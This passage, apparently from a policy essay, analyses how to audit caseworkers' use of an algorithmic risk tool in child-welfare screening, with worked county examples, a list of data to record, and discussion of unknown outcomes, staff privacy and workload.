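Because the answer is always yes or no, exactly one of the screener and the tool is right whenever they disagree. In County A, the screeners' first judgements were right in 130 of these cases, made up of 30 of the 80 where they switched to the tool's answer and 100 of the 220 where they kept their own. Their final judgements were right in 150, made up of 50 of the cases where they switched and the same 100 where they did not. The tool alone would have been right in 170, made up of those 50 and the 120 where the screeners kept a wrong answer.

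The tool therefore helps in County A, although the screeners would do even better by following it every time. It does harm in County B, because the screeners give up 60 right answers to gain 20. Yet the final agreement rate is 78% in both counties, because the 700 initial agreements and the 80 switches look the same in the records. OxRec's agreement rate was also 78%, which is consistent with either case.

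The audit also shows how well the screeners judge when to trust the tool. In County A, they switched to the tool's answer in 29% of the cases where it was right (50 of 170) and 23% of those where it was wrong (30 of 130). Their choices were only slightly better than chance. If they had switched in 80 cases picked at random, they would have ended up with about 141 right answers, because the tool was right more often than they were. So random switching would have produced about 11 of the 20 extra right answers, and only about nine came from the screeners' choice of cases. Better training might improve that choice. If it didn't, the county would have to ask what its screeners' discretion was adding to accuracy.

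### What the agency must record

Each part of this calculation depends on something that the agency has to log at the time:

- The worker's first judgement, before the score appears. Without it, nobody can tell the 80 switches from the 700 agreements.
- The score or recommendation exactly as the screen showed it. If the software has a fault, the auditor can then compare what the worker saw with the correct score.
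- The final decision, including any change by a supervisor.
- A reason whenever the worker and the tool first disagree, whether or not the worker switches. Requiring one only for overrides would make agreeing the easier choice.
- The outcome, with missed dangers and needless investigations counted separately. Twenty more right answers may be a bad bargain if they come with several more injured children.

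An auditor can use screeners' reasons to see which kinds of knowledge help. If screeners who stick to their judgment because a relative has moved in are usually right, and those who do so because the family "has a long history" are usually wrong, the county can use that finding to train screeners.

The first judgement only approximates what the worker would have decided without a tool. A worker who knows that a recommendation is coming may think less carefully or try to guess it. A county could check this by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases, as the trials did.

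### Missing outcomes, watched staff and workload

In practice, auditors don't know the right answer in every case. Suppose screeners in County A held firm against the tool in 220 cases. The county can't establish the outcome in 60 of them, and the screeners were right in 70 of the other 160. If they were also right in all 60 unknown cases, they made 180 right decisions with the tool, and the tool alone would have made 140. If they were wrong in all 60, they made 120 and the tool alone would have made 200. The auditor therefore can't tell whether screeners using the tool do better than the tool alone.

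The auditor can still tell whether the tool helped, because that depends only on the 80 switches, of which 50 were improvements and 30 were not. An agency with little time should therefore trace the outcomes of switches first.

Some outcomes will stay hidden even then, because of selective labels. A county could visit a random sample of the families it had screened out, but that would intrude on people it had just decided to leave alone. Complete information about abuse would require what Keddell calls an "extreme level of surveillance", since most abuse happens at home. The British government closed ContactPoint, its database of all children, in 2010 after objections about privacy and family surveillance.

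Such an audit also monitors the staff. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy. There is also a practical danger that workers who expect managers to judge them on a first answer will record whatever looks safest. Allegheny County's screeners already felt pressure over how often they overrode the tool.

Managers have a good reason not to use the log this way. If 20 screeners share County A's 1,000 decisions, each switches about four times, far too few to show who uses the tool well. Even for the whole office, a split as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur by chance about 3% of the time if switching made no difference. The county could publish results for the office, let screeners see their own, and keep individual records out of disciplinary decisions.

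The extra work looks manageable. If a first judgement takes ten seconds and a written reason two minutes, 1,000 decisions with 300 disagreements would take about 13 hours of staff time. In an office that makes 80 decisions a day, that is about an hour a day across all staff. Tracing outcomes takes longer. At half an hour per file, following up all 300 disagreements would take 150 hours, and following up only the 80 switches would take 40. An agency could keep the log for a few weeks each year instead of permanently, which would also limit how much it watches its staff. But if the outcome is a child's removal within two years, the agency must wait two years for the results, and the county may be using a different version of the tool by then.
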